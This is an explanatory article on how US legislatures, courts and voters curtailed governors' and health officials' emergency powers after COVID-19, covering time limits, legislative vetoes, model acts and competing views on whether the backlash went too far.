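# Legislative backlash against emergency powers after crises

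## Emergency powers and how they are withdrawn

An emergency power is authority that a legislature grants in advance, for officials to use when a crisis leaves no time for ordinary lawmaking. In the United States, a president, governor or health official usually first makes an emergency declaration, which formally activates powers unavailable in ordinary times. The official then issues emergency orders, binding rules under the declaration such as a business closure or a mask mandate. After a crisis in which officials have used these powers heavily, legislatures, courts and voters sometimes take some of them away. A curtailment is any lasting legal reduction of emergency authority, whether by statute, constitutional amendment or court ruling.

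In 1792 Congress allowed the president to call out the militia against an insurrection if he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794, during a revolt against the federal whiskey tax, and took command of the troops when the revolt continued. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) treats this as the start of a lasting pattern, in which Congress passes laws giving the president special powers to use at his discretion, and the president gives notice by proclamation that he is using them.

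### Who holds emergency powers

Most of the president's emergency powers are "standby" powers, which are dormant until the president declares a national emergency. In 1973, a Senate committee counted some 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, later identified 123 statutory powers that may become available to a president who declares an emergency. The Senate's count also included some powers that need no declaration, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a decline. Congress may amend or repeal any of these powers, and since the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president has had to name the statutes that a declaration activates.

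Every governor can declare at least one type of emergency. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, the law professor Gregory Schwab describes the state statutes of the 1970s and after as a "toolbox" that a governor unlocks with a proclamation, including powers to suspend laws, move public money and commandeer private property. Many states modelled their statutes on a 1972 example act from the Council of State Governments, which was designed to cover all hazards, whereas earlier planning had centred on military attack. The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 adds considerable power to a traditionally weak office, whose holder shares executive authority with several other elected officials. In a declared disaster, the governor can issue orders with the force of law and suspend certain regulations, as Radcliffe (2026) explains in *GOP lawmaker Seeks limits on Texas governor Before Hinojosa takes office*.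 Governors also have a financial reason to declare emergencies, because federal disaster aid in practice depends on an active state declaration.

State and local health officials have further powers, some of which they can use without a declaration, such as isolating the sick and quarantining the exposed. These powers come from the police power, a state's inherent authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people. The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution leaves this power with the states, and as early as 1824 the Supreme Court listed quarantine and health laws among the matters that belonged to them. The federal government has much less authority to impose health restrictions and cannot simply order a state to carry out federal standards.

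Within a state, the police power rests first with the legislature, which delegates parts of it to the governor, the health department and local boards of health. How far the legislature may take those parts back is disputed. Schwab wants courts to treat emergency response as a core function of the governor's office, which a legislature should not be free to strip of its substance. But Schwab also acknowledges that state courts have generally found little power in that office beyond what constitutions and statutes expressly grant and what is necessary to carry out those grants. On that reading, most of a governor's emergency authority is delegated by the legislature.

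Two financial authorities can be used without a presidential declaration of emergency. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to make emergency loans to borrowers other than ordinary banks. The Treasury controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created to steady the dollar and the Treasury later used in financial rescues.

### Short disasters and a long one

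Most state emergency statutes were written for short events such as floods, tornadoes or riots. Officials had occasionally stretched them further, as when eight governors used emergency powers against the opioid epidemic between 2014 and early 2018. But statewide emergencies had never been in force in every state at once. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, city officials ordered most of the school and church closures, while governors did little.

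COVID-19 was the first event for which every governor issued an emergency declaration. The first came on January 29, 2020, in the Northern Mariana Islands, according to *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, by Davis, Dedon and colleagues at the associations of governors and state health officials and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By March 15, all 55 states and territories had issued one. Most states already limited declarations to 30 or 60 days, so their governors had to renew them repeatedly.

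Before the pandemic, at least 41 state and territorial statutes gave legislatures some role in an emergency, most often the power to end it. Under that design, the governor's powers continued unless the legislature acted to stop them. Only about ten states and territories went further, for instance by requiring lawmakers' agreement before an emergency could continue. Much of the struggle after 2020 was over whether emergency powers should continue when the legislature did nothing.

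### The ways authority is lost

The mildest way to curb emergency powers is a time limit, under which a declaration or order expires after a set number of days unless someone extends it. Maryland's 1776 constitution limited the governor's embargoes to thirty days, and in 2021 Wyoming set a ten-day limit on orders restricting people's movement or activities. How much power a time limit takes away depends almost entirely on who can extend the declaration or order. If the governor alone decides, it may take away very little. For example, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had renewed or amended a 2021 border-disaster proclamation at least 69 times by October 2026.

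Under a ratification requirement, an emergency measure lapses unless the legislature votes to approve it. A 2023 West Virginia statute, included in the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*, ends a governor's emergency after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. In Virginia, a governor's emergency orders last 45 days, and since 2022 the governor has been barred from then issuing the same or a similar order without action by the legislature.

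A legislative veto lets a legislature cancel an executive act on its own, without passing a bill that the executive can veto. Ohio's legislature gave itself one in 2021. By a vote of both chambers, it can rescind a health department order against an infectious disease, and the department may not issue a similar order for the next 60 days. Ohio's lawmakers must still act to end an order, whereas in West Virginia an emergency ends if lawmakers do nothing. The US Supreme Court struck down the federal legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but that decision does not settle what state constitutions allow. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* classes 24 states as having a legislative veto over administrative rules.

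While these rules apply to a particular declaration or order, a sunset clause ends a whole law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which let the president control wages and prices, expired in 1974 without Congress having to repeal it.

Other restrictions ban a particular measure, such as a vaccine mandate, however grave the emergency, but do not limit how long an emergency can last. North Dakota, for example, barred its state health officer from requiring face coverings. The ban would apply even to a far deadlier disease than COVID-19, unless the legislature changed the law.

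Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject, is harder to classify. Montana took a power away from every county and town when it prohibited local governments from restricting people's access to private businesses. West Virginia, by contrast, let the governor direct the state health officer to set emergency policies that local health departments must follow. Davis and colleagues classify that kind of law as an enhancement of state power, while noting that it reduces local officials' flexibility. Whether authority has been lost or only moved upward depends on whether the state government keeps the power for itself.

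Courts can limit an emergency power by reading its statute narrowly, even if the legislature does not amend it. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had used them to impose duties that, according to the American Society of International Law, reached 145% on certain Chinese goods. The statute remains in force, and presidents may still use it for other purposes.

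Courts can limit emergency powers under two doctrines. Under the major questions doctrine, the US Supreme Court requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance, so a power granted in general terms may not cover its boldest uses. The nondelegation doctrine bars a legislature from handing its lawmaking power to the executive without adequate standards. A court that applies it can strike down the grant itself, as Michigan's Supreme Court did in 2020 with a 1945 emergency statute. Litigants filed around 1,000 lawsuits against pandemic orders, and Schwab finds that only one led to a permanent loss of a governor's emergency powers. That count excludes powers that belong to health officials. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, held that the state's health secretary had exceeded the authority granted by statute, but it left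 the governor's underlying powers in place.

A legislature can also cut off funding for an activity it has not banned. Montana law, for example, prohibits the state from spending public money to carry out a president's pandemic order once the state's attorney general has found the order unconstitutional.

Last, a power can be lost in practice without any change in the law if nobody is in post to use it. If a county's health officer resigns under threats and nobody competent will take the job, the authority to quarantine remains in statute, but there may be no one to sign the order. The county has lost practical capacity rather than legal authority, though the effect on residents in an outbreak may be the same.

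### Losing a power and declining to use it

An official may also hold a power, have the staff to use it, and choose not to. In the spring of 2020, forty-three governors issued stay-at-home orders, while the other seven only encouraged people to stay at home. The State Legislative Leaders Foundation's *Who's in Charge Here* observes that some governors declared an emergency mainly to ease access to federal funds, and that their declarations at first changed little in daily life. None of these governors had lost any of their powers, and some even used their emergency powers to loosen restrictions by overriding local mandates.

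A state may issue no mask order in a later epidemic because a statute forbids one, because the governor thinks masks are useless, or because the governor thinks they are useful but fears the voters. Only the statute curtails emergency powers, and only the statute binds a successor with different views. The absence of an order therefore does not by itself show that those powers were curtailed.

In November 2026, days after the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship, the Republican state representative Brian Harrison urged Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session and limit the governor's emergency powers before she took office. Harrison's proposal would end emergency orders after 30 days without legislative approval and forbid governors to suspend statutes. Harrison said that the demand was not personal and that he had made it four years earlier, when Abbott won re-election.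 The Democratic attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, agreed that the powers needed limits but objected to the timing. Even if Abbott had used the powers sparingly, Hinojosa would still have inherited them in full.

### The question and three answers to it

The central question is whether heavy use of emergency powers in one crisis leaves governments with weaker powers in the next and, if so, whether the public is worse off. This question applies to any crisis in which officials might use such powers, including one caused by artificial intelligence.

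One view, which Schwab defends, is that the backlash went too far and took away the capacity for fast, unified action that emergencies demand. A second is that it restored a missing check. The Washington Policy Center's *Requiring Legislative Oversight of Emergency Powers* argues that legislatures give executives emergency powers because legislatures are slow to assemble, and that the transfer is supposed to be brief. The third view is that legal limits on emergency powers do not last, because executives learn to renew their powers and work around the limits, while legislatures seldom enforce them.

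Some of the advocates have a stake in the matter, though their arguments may still be good. Schwab was once general counsel of Pennsylvania, whose voters cut back the governor's powers in 2021. Dew and Murray (2021) argued for the second view in *State legislatures should be reining in executive emergency powers*, published on the website of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues over what it regards as government overreach.

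### Timeline

- 1973 to 1977: A Senate committee catalogues the president's emergency powers. Congress passes the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977.
- 2008 to 2010: The Federal Reserve and the Treasury rescue financial firms and markets, and Congress then narrows the powers they used.
- 2020 to 2023: Every governor declares an emergency by mid-March 2020. State legislatures pass a wave of restrictions in 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amend their constitution that May, and further state limits follow in 2022 and 2023. The US Supreme Court rules against several federal pandemic measures.
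- 2026: The Supreme Court rejects the emergency tariffs in February. In November Harrison makes his demand in Texas, and Wisconsin's voters, as Goldstein (2026), in *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here's what that means*, reports, turn down an amendment that would have stopped the government from closing places of worship in an emergency. The margin, according to Catholic Culture's *Wisconsin voters back closing of houses of worship during 'emergencies'*, was 51.9% to 48.1%.

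## The case that the backlash went too far

Many of those who think legislatures cut too deeply are public health lawyers. Two of the best known are Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and Lawrence Gostin, who teaches public health law at Georgetown. Both think the emergency laws in force in 2020 were too weak as well as too broad. They were too weak because most of them focus on short events and do not clearly allow orders that restrict large groups of people for long periods. Nor did any law oblige officials to respond to a health threat, according to Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024), which summarises an article by Mello and colleagues in the *BMJ*. The laws were too broad because they held officials less accountable than the public expected. On this view, a good reform would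 have clarified the powers and strengthened the checks on them, but Mello and colleagues argue that legislatures mostly just took powers away.

Schwab, who makes the case for governors, concedes that "much of the legislative concern was well-founded." The emergency stretched from weeks into years, and unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020. Schwab accepts that some governors imposed restrictions that proved unnecessary or kept a declaration going after the need had passed, but he objects to the legislatures' remedy.

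### Speed, discretion and the next crisis

The argument starts from the claim that emergencies require discretion as much as speed. A governor can decide within hours and has the National Guard and a professional emergency agency to carry out the decision. Forty-two governors can suspend statutes or regulations that hinder a response. Officials need discretion because nobody can know in advance which measures a new threat will require. Mello and colleagues say this is why the older laws left the choice of measures to officials.

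Critics of the backlash also argue that legislatures cannot make up for weaker executive powers in an emergency. Forty state legislatures are part-time, and even Pennsylvania's full-time House had only 79 session days in 2025. In 14 states, only the governor could call a special session before the pandemic. COVID-19 also made it hard for legislators to meet. Mississippi's legislature had a large outbreak in July 2020, and New Hampshire's tried a drive-in session the following January.

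The last premise is that laws written in anger at one crisis bind officials in a different one. Schwab imagines a Montana wildfire that is still burning when the state's new 21-day limit on emergency declarations runs out, and a legislature of ranchers and small business owners that fails to gather a quorum. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022) similarly argue in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* that the next epidemic may carry different risks from COVID-19 and endanger different people. They also expect the new limits to do the most harm in Black, Indigenous and other communities of color, which COVID-19 had already hit disproportionately.

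Speed matters most in the first days of an emergency, which a limit of 21 or 30 days does not affect. The need for speed is therefore mainly an argument against bans, which remove a tool from the outset, and against very short limits such as Wyoming's ten days. Critics of a 30-day limit have to argue that the legislature will be unable or unwilling to meet in time.

The harm is also largely a prediction. Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no study of the new limits' effects, and they called the evidence on the pandemic measures themselves incomplete. In 2026, Schwab still left it to future research to test whether emergency response had suffered.

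### Schwab's test for a bad limit

Schwab divides limits on governors into "structural disablements" and "principled constraints". A structural disablement paralyses the state's ability to respond. His examples are declarations that expire automatically after a short time, legislative vetoes that bypass the governor, and flat bans on particular measures. A principled constraint makes the governor answer for a decision without taking away the power to make it. For example, the legislature might meet automatically in a long emergency, or rescind a single order while the declaration stays in force. Schwab accepts time limits of 60 to 90 days if they are easy to extend, and rejects limits of 10 to 30 days. He admits that the line can blur. He says the pandemic-era changes "are not borderline cases", but some of them are.

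Kentucky's 2021 law fits Schwab's description best. A declaration lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, and the rule covers tornadoes and floods as well as epidemics. Recovery from a bad tornado can take longer than that, and federal aid may stall if the declaration lapses. But Kentucky's governor can call a special session to ask lawmakers for an extension before the deadline. Schwab's first proposal is similar. He would have the legislature meet automatically once an emergency had lasted 30 or 60 days, unless its leaders waived the session. The main difference is that under his plan the emergency would continue if lawmakers did nothing.

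Ohio limits a governor's emergency declaration to 90 days, which is within the range Schwab accepts. He objects to the legislature's power to rescind orders, which he describes as belonging to a standing committee. But rescinding a health department order takes a vote of both chambers, so a handful of legislators cannot end a statewide response. The power may well be unconstitutional, since state courts have struck down nearly every legislative veto challenged before them. In 2025 Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected one that had let as few as four legislators block an administrative rule indefinitely. Even if Ohio's power is unconstitutional, it need not paralyse a response, because health orders continue if lawmakers do nothing.

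Arkansas is even harder to classify. Its public health emergencies last 60 days, and a requested extension is approved unless a legislative council votes against it. The length and the default both favour the governor, but a committee can end the emergency, which Schwab counts as a disablement. Tennessee cut its limit from 60 days to 45, which falls between his two ranges. His distinction raises a good question about any limit, whether the response can continue if the legislature does not act, but it does not support a single verdict on all the laws of 2021.

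Others in public health law criticize the new laws more selectively. Mello and colleagues think some of the new procedural checks, such as a duty to explain a health order, could help. They most strongly criticize laws that ban mask mandates, vaccine mandates or stay-at-home orders altogether. James Hodge of Arizona State University co-wrote a 2021 article whose title described the new laws as "assaults" on public health emergency powers. In June 2026, however, he told NPR (*Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks*) that some of the changes built accountability into the use of highly restrictive measures and that he was "fine with that."

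### How many laws, and in how many states

Elizabeth Platt and colleagues at Temple University published the largest count in the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). They found that state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority in under 17 months, and 191 became law, seven of them over a governor's veto. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021) reports that journalists at Kaiser Health News had already reviewed hundreds of bills by September 2021. The published totals differ mainly because they cover different things.

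| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt and colleagues | January 2021 to May 2022 | All new laws on emergency health authority, including those that expand it | 191 laws in 43 states and Washington, DC |
| Platt and colleagues, narrower category | Same | Laws limiting emergency authority | 65 laws in 25 states |
| Moran-McCabe and Baumle | Same | Laws in effect that limit governors or state health officials | 21 states |
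| Davis and colleagues | 2020 and 2021 sessions | Laws limiting governors or state health officials | At least 70 laws in at least 25 states |
| Kaiser Health News, via Health Policy Institute of Ohio | Start of the pandemic to September 2021 | Laws permanently weakening public health authority | At least 26 states |
| Mello and colleagues, via Stanford Health Policy | January 2021 to April 2023 | Restrictions that extend beyond COVID-19 | 65 laws in 24 states |
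| Schwab | Since the start of the pandemic | States where governors lost power through a statute, an amendment or a court ruling | 16 states with about 43% of the US population |

The figure of 191 laws is the easiest to misread. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Tracking public health authority changes 2021 2022 legislative sessions* (2023) counts 65 that limited emergency authority, 17 that strengthened it, 163 that regulated particular measures such as vaccination or masks, and 30 that preempted local rules, with some laws in more than one category. Stanford Health Policy describes all but 17 of the 191 as constraints, and Axios' *COVID's legacy* (2025) reports that most of them curbed officials' power. The breakdown does not establish either claim, because a law that regulates a measure may also support it. *Recent state legislative attempts to restructure public health authority*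 explains that the researchers separated laws that limit a measure from laws that support it, for example by letting more professions give vaccines, only in later tracking. Many of the 163 no doubt restricted officials, but 65 is the safer figure for laws that reduced authority. The 65 laws that Mello and colleagues studied are a different set, which runs a year later and leaves out restrictions that applied only to COVID-19.

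Temple researchers produced both figures, 25 states and 21 states, for the same months. The count of 25 includes limits on local health officials. The count of 21 includes only laws already in effect that limit state-level officials, and it leaves out Pennsylvania, where a constitutional amendment reduced the governor's powers.

Davis and colleagues found that 15 states had passed laws on governors' powers in 2021 and 21 had passed laws on public health authority, with some states in both groups. Schwab adds Michigan, where a court took power from the governor, to the 15. His total is probably low, since his own footnotes cite new time limits in Arizona and Virginia, which he doesn't count. But counting states gives a single restriction the same weight as a wholesale transfer of power. Texas accounts for about a fifth of the population in Schwab's 43%. Its legislature took away the governor's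 power to restrict businesses, but Governor Abbott has kept renewing disaster proclamations for years.

Legislatures have continued to pass such laws, though more slowly. *Recent state legislative attempts to restructure public health authority* counts 42 further enacted bills between May 2022 and October 2023. NPR reported the most recent tally in June 2026. The Network for Public Health Law, which supports health departments, found that more than half of states had changed their state, city or local powers. At least 15 laws in 11 states restricted declarations of public health emergencies.

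NPR also names Kansas as a place that has hampered quarantine. A recent Kansas law, passed over the governor's veto, relieves the police of helping to enforce orders. But the state's health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine, according to ASTHO, the association of state health officials. A state can therefore appear in these counts even though much of the power remains at another level of government.

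Most of these figures come from organisations that represent health officials or help them oppose such laws. That is a reason to check what each headline number includes, though not to doubt that the laws exist.

### Whose majority?

Schwab also argues that many of the legislatures had a poor claim to speak for the public. Governors have to win a statewide vote, while legislators win districts whose boundaries may favour one party. In 2018, Democratic candidates won 54% of the vote for Wisconsin's Assembly but 36% of the seats. In Pennsylvania they won 54% of the legislative vote but 46% of the seats, and in Michigan they won 52% of the vote for the House but 47% of the seats. Republican majorities in all three states then tried to strip powers from Democratic governors. Schwab wants courts to stop deferring to legislatures in such cases.

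The argument covers fewer states than he suggests. Only four of his sixteen states (Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan and Pennsylvania) had a Democratic governor facing a Republican legislature when the governor lost the powers. In eleven others, Republican legislatures limited Republican governors, and in New York a Democratic legislature took powers back from a Democratic governor. Wisconsin, which has the most lopsided figures, is not among the sixteen. In Michigan, a court whose justices are elected statewide ended the power.

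Republicans won 55% of Ohio's statewide vote in 2020 by Schwab's own figures, though he calls the legislature a "gerrymandered minority". The district map helped turn that majority into 64% of House seats and 76% of Senate seats, and may have given Republicans the supermajority they needed to override the veto of Governor Mike DeWine, a fellow Republican.

His strongest remaining case is Pennsylvania, where voters agreed with the legislature. Governor Tom Wolf had vetoed about a dozen bills against his administration's pandemic orders, so Republican leaders turned to constitutional amendments, which do not need a governor's signature. Voters approved them in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%. Voters in Texas and Louisiana later approved amendments protecting religious services, with 62% and 79% in favour.

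Schwab replies that the Pennsylvania vote took place at a municipal primary, in which only about 22% of registered voters cast a ballot. Yet elsewhere in the article he cites the same vote as evidence that the electorate can restrain governors without legislatures dismantling governors' powers. It is hard to treat the vote as both a healthy check and a minority's seizure of power. He also notes that nearly all the governors who faced voters during the pandemic kept their jobs. This is weak evidence about emergency powers, since by his own account only 2% of voters nationally named COVID-19 as a top issue in 2022.

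His better point is that such a change is hard to reverse. Democrats won control of Pennsylvania's House in 2022, under new district maps, but by then the 21-day limit was in the state constitution. Removing it would take the approval of two successive legislatures and another statewide vote.

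## The case that legislatures restored a missing check

Supporters of Pennsylvania's amendment see the same history as evidence that the governor's emergency powers lacked a check. In the first 11 months of the pandemic, Governor Wolf renewed his emergency declaration four times without needing anyone's agreement. *The Lockdown Showdown*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a brewery that had spent more than $10,000 on a heated patio when Wolf closed the state's bars and restaurants, indoors and outdoors, for the night before Thanksgiving 2020. The magazine accepts that a governor needs special powers at the start of a pandemic, but objects that eight months later one official could still decide on a Monday that bars must close that Wednesday.

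### When an emergency stops being one

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Principled Limitations on Executive Emergency Powers*, written in the pandemic's seventh month, argues that a governor who changes the law by order is doing the legislature's work. It treats such an order as an exception to the rule that legislatures make law, valid only while the order serves the purpose for which the exception exists.

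The case also depends on the claim that an emergency is brief by definition. In *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies*, Boucek, Greenberg and colleagues define an emergency as a problem that lawmakers are incapable of addressing in time, as opposed to one they have chosen to leave alone, and they would let a governor take sole control only of such problems. That definition covers a fire spreading through a city but not a long-running dispute over immigration. A pandemic may qualify at first but stop qualifying after some weeks, even while people are still dying, because lawmakers have had time to meet and deliberate. Yet Deere (2021) observes in *Governing by Executive Order During the Covid-19 Pandemic* that almost all fifty states entered 2021 under a state of emergency more than nine months old.

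As early as April 2020, Paul Diller, a law professor in Oregon, thought the governor should have to renew her emergency orders regularly, though he did not call them unnecessary, according to Willamette Week's *Willamette University Law Professor Says Gov. Kate Brown’s Emergency Orders on COVID-19* (2020). In *Emergency Rule* (2023), Diller argues that rule by emergency order also reduces the public's say in local policy. In *Governors Slightly More Bound* (2024), he faults even the Uniform Law Commission's proposed reform for letting governors rule indefinitely.

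Postell (2022), in *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, argues that governors were using old emergency statutes in ways the lawmakers who passed them never considered. Idaho's dated from the 1960s, when lawmakers feared a nuclear attack. Legislatures consented to these powers when they passed the statutes, but a vote taken then is weak evidence of whether the public's representatives would agree to close restaurants for months.

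The argument is weakest in assuming that a crisis becomes less urgent as it goes on. Governor Jay Inslee of Washington said in October 2021 that he still had to act at once, and that he could not name a criterion for ending the emergency because the virus kept mutating. A new variant can create a new emergency during an existing one, but Inslee's position would justify rule by order for as long as a disease keeps changing.

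Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court took up the critics' case in May 2023, in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*. Several states had sought to defend the "Title 42" orders, which restricted immigration on the ground of preventing the spread of COVID-19. The federal emergency had just expired, and the Court disposed of the case with a procedural order (Justia, *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, 2023). Gorsuch attached a statement, which has no legal force. He suggested that the pandemic had brought perhaps the worst peacetime "intrusions on civil liberties" in American history, and complained that legislatures had too often fallen silent while executives issued decrees (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Justice Gorsuch on COVID-19 and Emergency Government*). He also suggested that states re-examine the scope of emergency powers, which many had already done.

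The law professor Stephen Vladeck, in *28. Justice Gorsuch and the COVID Emergency*, calls Gorsuch's historical claim ridiculous, given slavery. He adds that every federal measure on Gorsuch's list relied on a statute. The Biden administration may have misread those statutes, but it never claimed an inherent power to act without them. This is a good answer to the charge that executives seized power, but it does not support leaving the powers unchanged, because a legislature is entitled to take back authority it has delegated.

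### The power legislatures already had

Defenders of the old laws reply that legislatures already had a check and mostly did not use it. Avi Weiss's *Binding the Bound*, a 2021 study of all fifty states' emergency statutes, counts 27 states in which lawmakers could end an emergency by resolution at any time. Lawmakers who let an emergency continue may have agreed with the governor or preferred that the governor take the blame.

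Pennsylvania was one of the 27. In June 2020 both chambers of its legislature voted to end the emergency. Governor Wolf vetoed the resolution, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could, because a resolution with the effect of legislation must go to the governor. Ending the emergency therefore required a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which means a governor can keep an emergency going with the support of little more than a third of one chamber. Reason notes that impeaching Wolf would have been easier, since that takes only a simple majority in the House before the Senate's supermajority vote.

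Weiss does not separate resolutions that a governor can veto from those he cannot, so it is unclear how many other states had the same problem. In Louisiana, a majority of either chamber could end an emergency, but only as a whole. If lawmakers had ended the declaration so that restaurants could reopen, they would also have ended the governor's other emergency measures, including ones they supported. Weiss calls this an "on/off switch" and found only two states, Kansas and New York, whose statutes expressly let the legislature cancel a single order. Kentucky's lawmakers had no power to end an emergency, and only the governor could call them into special session.

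So the check was weaker than the count of 27 suggests, but it did exist in the nine states that, by Weiss's count, already required legislative approval to renew an emergency.

### Resistance and who makes the rules

Weiss argues that the public resisted pandemic rules partly because the statutes gave governors nearly all the rulemaking power. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, and that a fair procedure represents the concerns of those affected. Reasonable people disagreed about the trade-offs in closing schools or choosing which shops were essential, and no representative body had debated them.

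The design also gave legislators a reason to posture. Voters could not blame deaths or bankruptcies on legislators who had no say in the policy, so a governor's opponents could denounce every restriction without defending an alternative. Weiss expects that legislators who had to approve the rules would share the blame for the results and be more willing to compromise.

The evidence for this is thin. Weiss cites an April 2020 poll in which 82% of Democrats but only 42% of Republicans thought state lockdowns were constitutional. Such a wide gap so early looks more like party loyalty than a judgment about procedure. He does not compare compliance in states where legislatures had more and less say. Michigan and Wisconsin, two of the nine states that required legislative approval, had some of the most bitter fights in the country. These fights may not count against him, because officials in both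 states issued orders under other statutes that did not require approval, until the courts stopped them.

Weiss's argument does not support most of the laws that followed, even if he is right about the cause. He thinks hard time limits swing "the pendulum too far" and neglect the need for speed. He would let a governor's orders take effect at once and go to the legislature after about 15 days. The orders would count as approved unless, say, 40% of the legislature asked for a review. Lawmakers would then debate for at most ten hours and vote. An order would stay in force during the review and lapse only if it failed to win a majority in both chambers. Lawmakers could also reject one clause and keep the rest.

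### The model act, clause by clause

The Pacific Legal Foundation preferred stricter limits and drafted them in its *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative association of state legislators and businesses that circulates model bills, published nearly identical wording under the same title. The act grants officials no new powers. Its limits apply to orders that bind the public, so officials remain free to issue nonbinding advice.

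Every such order, state or local, must be "narrowly tailored to serve a compelling public health or safety purpose." This is strict scrutiny, the test courts use for laws that infringe fundamental rights, and it puts the burden of proof on the government. The foundation had in mind orders in Connecticut, which let hair salons open while nail salons stayed closed, and Nevada, which admitted hundreds of gamblers to a casino while holding churches to smaller numbers. Under the act, a court could strike down an order partly because it treated similar groups unequally.

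This clause would change the law more than the foundation suggests. Courts do not usually treat running a business as a fundamental right, and they uphold most economic rules that have a rational basis. The act would apply the same test to an order closing bars as to one closing churches. That test would apply from the first hour of an emergency, although the foundation says its proposals do not alter officials' power to act swiftly at the start.

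The act also requires courts to expedite challenges "to the extent practicable." The foundation worries that judges will otherwise wait until the emergency has passed and the case is moot. Another clause allows only the governor to issue statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights more than trivially, on the ground that voters can hold a governor to account more easily than an appointed health official. The act's list of rights includes travel, work and assembly, so the clause covers almost any lockdown measure.

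Those statewide orders face two deadlines, which each state can adjust. They expire after seven days unless the legislature is in session with at least 15 days to consider them, or the governor calls it into session. Even then, they expire after 30 days unless the legislature ratifies them by joint resolution. Legislators may debate and vote remotely, which partly answers the objection that a pandemic can keep them from gathering. The governor may not reissue an order that lapsed or that lawmakers rejected, except once, for up to three days, if circumstances have changed significantly and the governor asks the legislature to reconsider.

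The act's deadlines apply only to orders that restrict rights, so the declaration itself can continue. A governor dealing with a tornado would keep access to federal aid after day 30, which means the objection that Schwab and others make to limits on whole declarations does not apply here. The foundation says legislators should "go on record" about orders that last beyond 30 days, but under the act an order also lapses if they never vote. Leaders of one chamber could end a restriction by not scheduling a vote, and no member would have to take a position. Weiss's plan handles this better because it requires a vote on any challenged order.

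### What the states enacted

Kentucky came close to the model act's timetable. Daniel Dew of the Pacific Legal Foundation advised some of its legislators, and the state's 2021 law includes the 30-day limit and bars any "substantially similar" declaration for the next 90 days. But Kentucky applied the limit to whole declarations, which left it with the problem with tornadoes that the model act avoids.

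Other states used parts of the design. *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021), a report by the Network for Public Health Law, which opposed the new laws, describes several. Kansas required legislative approval to extend a governor's emergency order and promised anyone aggrieved by an order a hearing within 72 hours, a firmer deadline than the model's. Florida adopted a seven-day expiry and a ban on reissuing orders, but applied them to local governments. The local governing body can extend an order, but only to 42 days in total. Florida also gave its legislature the power to terminate the governor's orders, but lawmakers must act to use it.

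The Network for Public Health Law attributes many of the state bills to a national campaign that ALEC coordinated. Dew's work in Kentucky is evidence of some outside influence. But legislators did not need ALEC to think of the idea. Kansas passed its first limits in June 2020, four months before the foundation's draft, and Michigan's Emergency Management Act already required lawmakers' approval after 28 days.

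The model act also doesn't ban any particular measure, whereas Kansas's 2021 law took away the governor's power to close businesses in a public health emergency. If lawmaking belongs to legislatures, they are entitled to pass such a ban. But the critics' main complaint was that nobody deliberated over the measures as the crisis unfolded, and a legislature that passes a ban decides the matter before the next crisis begins.

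### New York and the charge of partisanship

Concern about unchecked governors predates Republican objections in 2020. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, public health lawyers drafted a model emergency health statute that let legislatures end an emergency only after 60 days and by a two-thirds vote. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons objected to the lack of checks, and the drafters changed the rule to let a simple majority end an emergency at any time.

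In March 2020, during the pandemic, New York's legislature gave Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat, a broad additional power to issue directives. A year later he had issued 96, with about 60 still in effect, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Cuomo COVID powers reined in* (2021). On March 5, 2021, Democratic majorities in both chambers voted to withdraw the power, by 43 to 20 in the Senate and 107 to 43 in the Assembly. The Senate's Democratic leader, Andrea Stewart-Cousins, said a quick response had been necessary but the public now deserved "checks and balances," according to Axios' *New York lawmakers vote to strip Cuomo of pandemic emergency powers* (2021). Critics elsewhere gave the same reason.

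Political circumstances complicate this case. WITF's *New York Legislature Strips Cuomo of Extraordinary Powers With a Caveat* (2021) places the vote amid two political crises for Cuomo, who by then faced accusations from at least three women. Democrats had reasons unrelated to constitutional principle to distance themselves from him, and Cuomo said he supported the bill.

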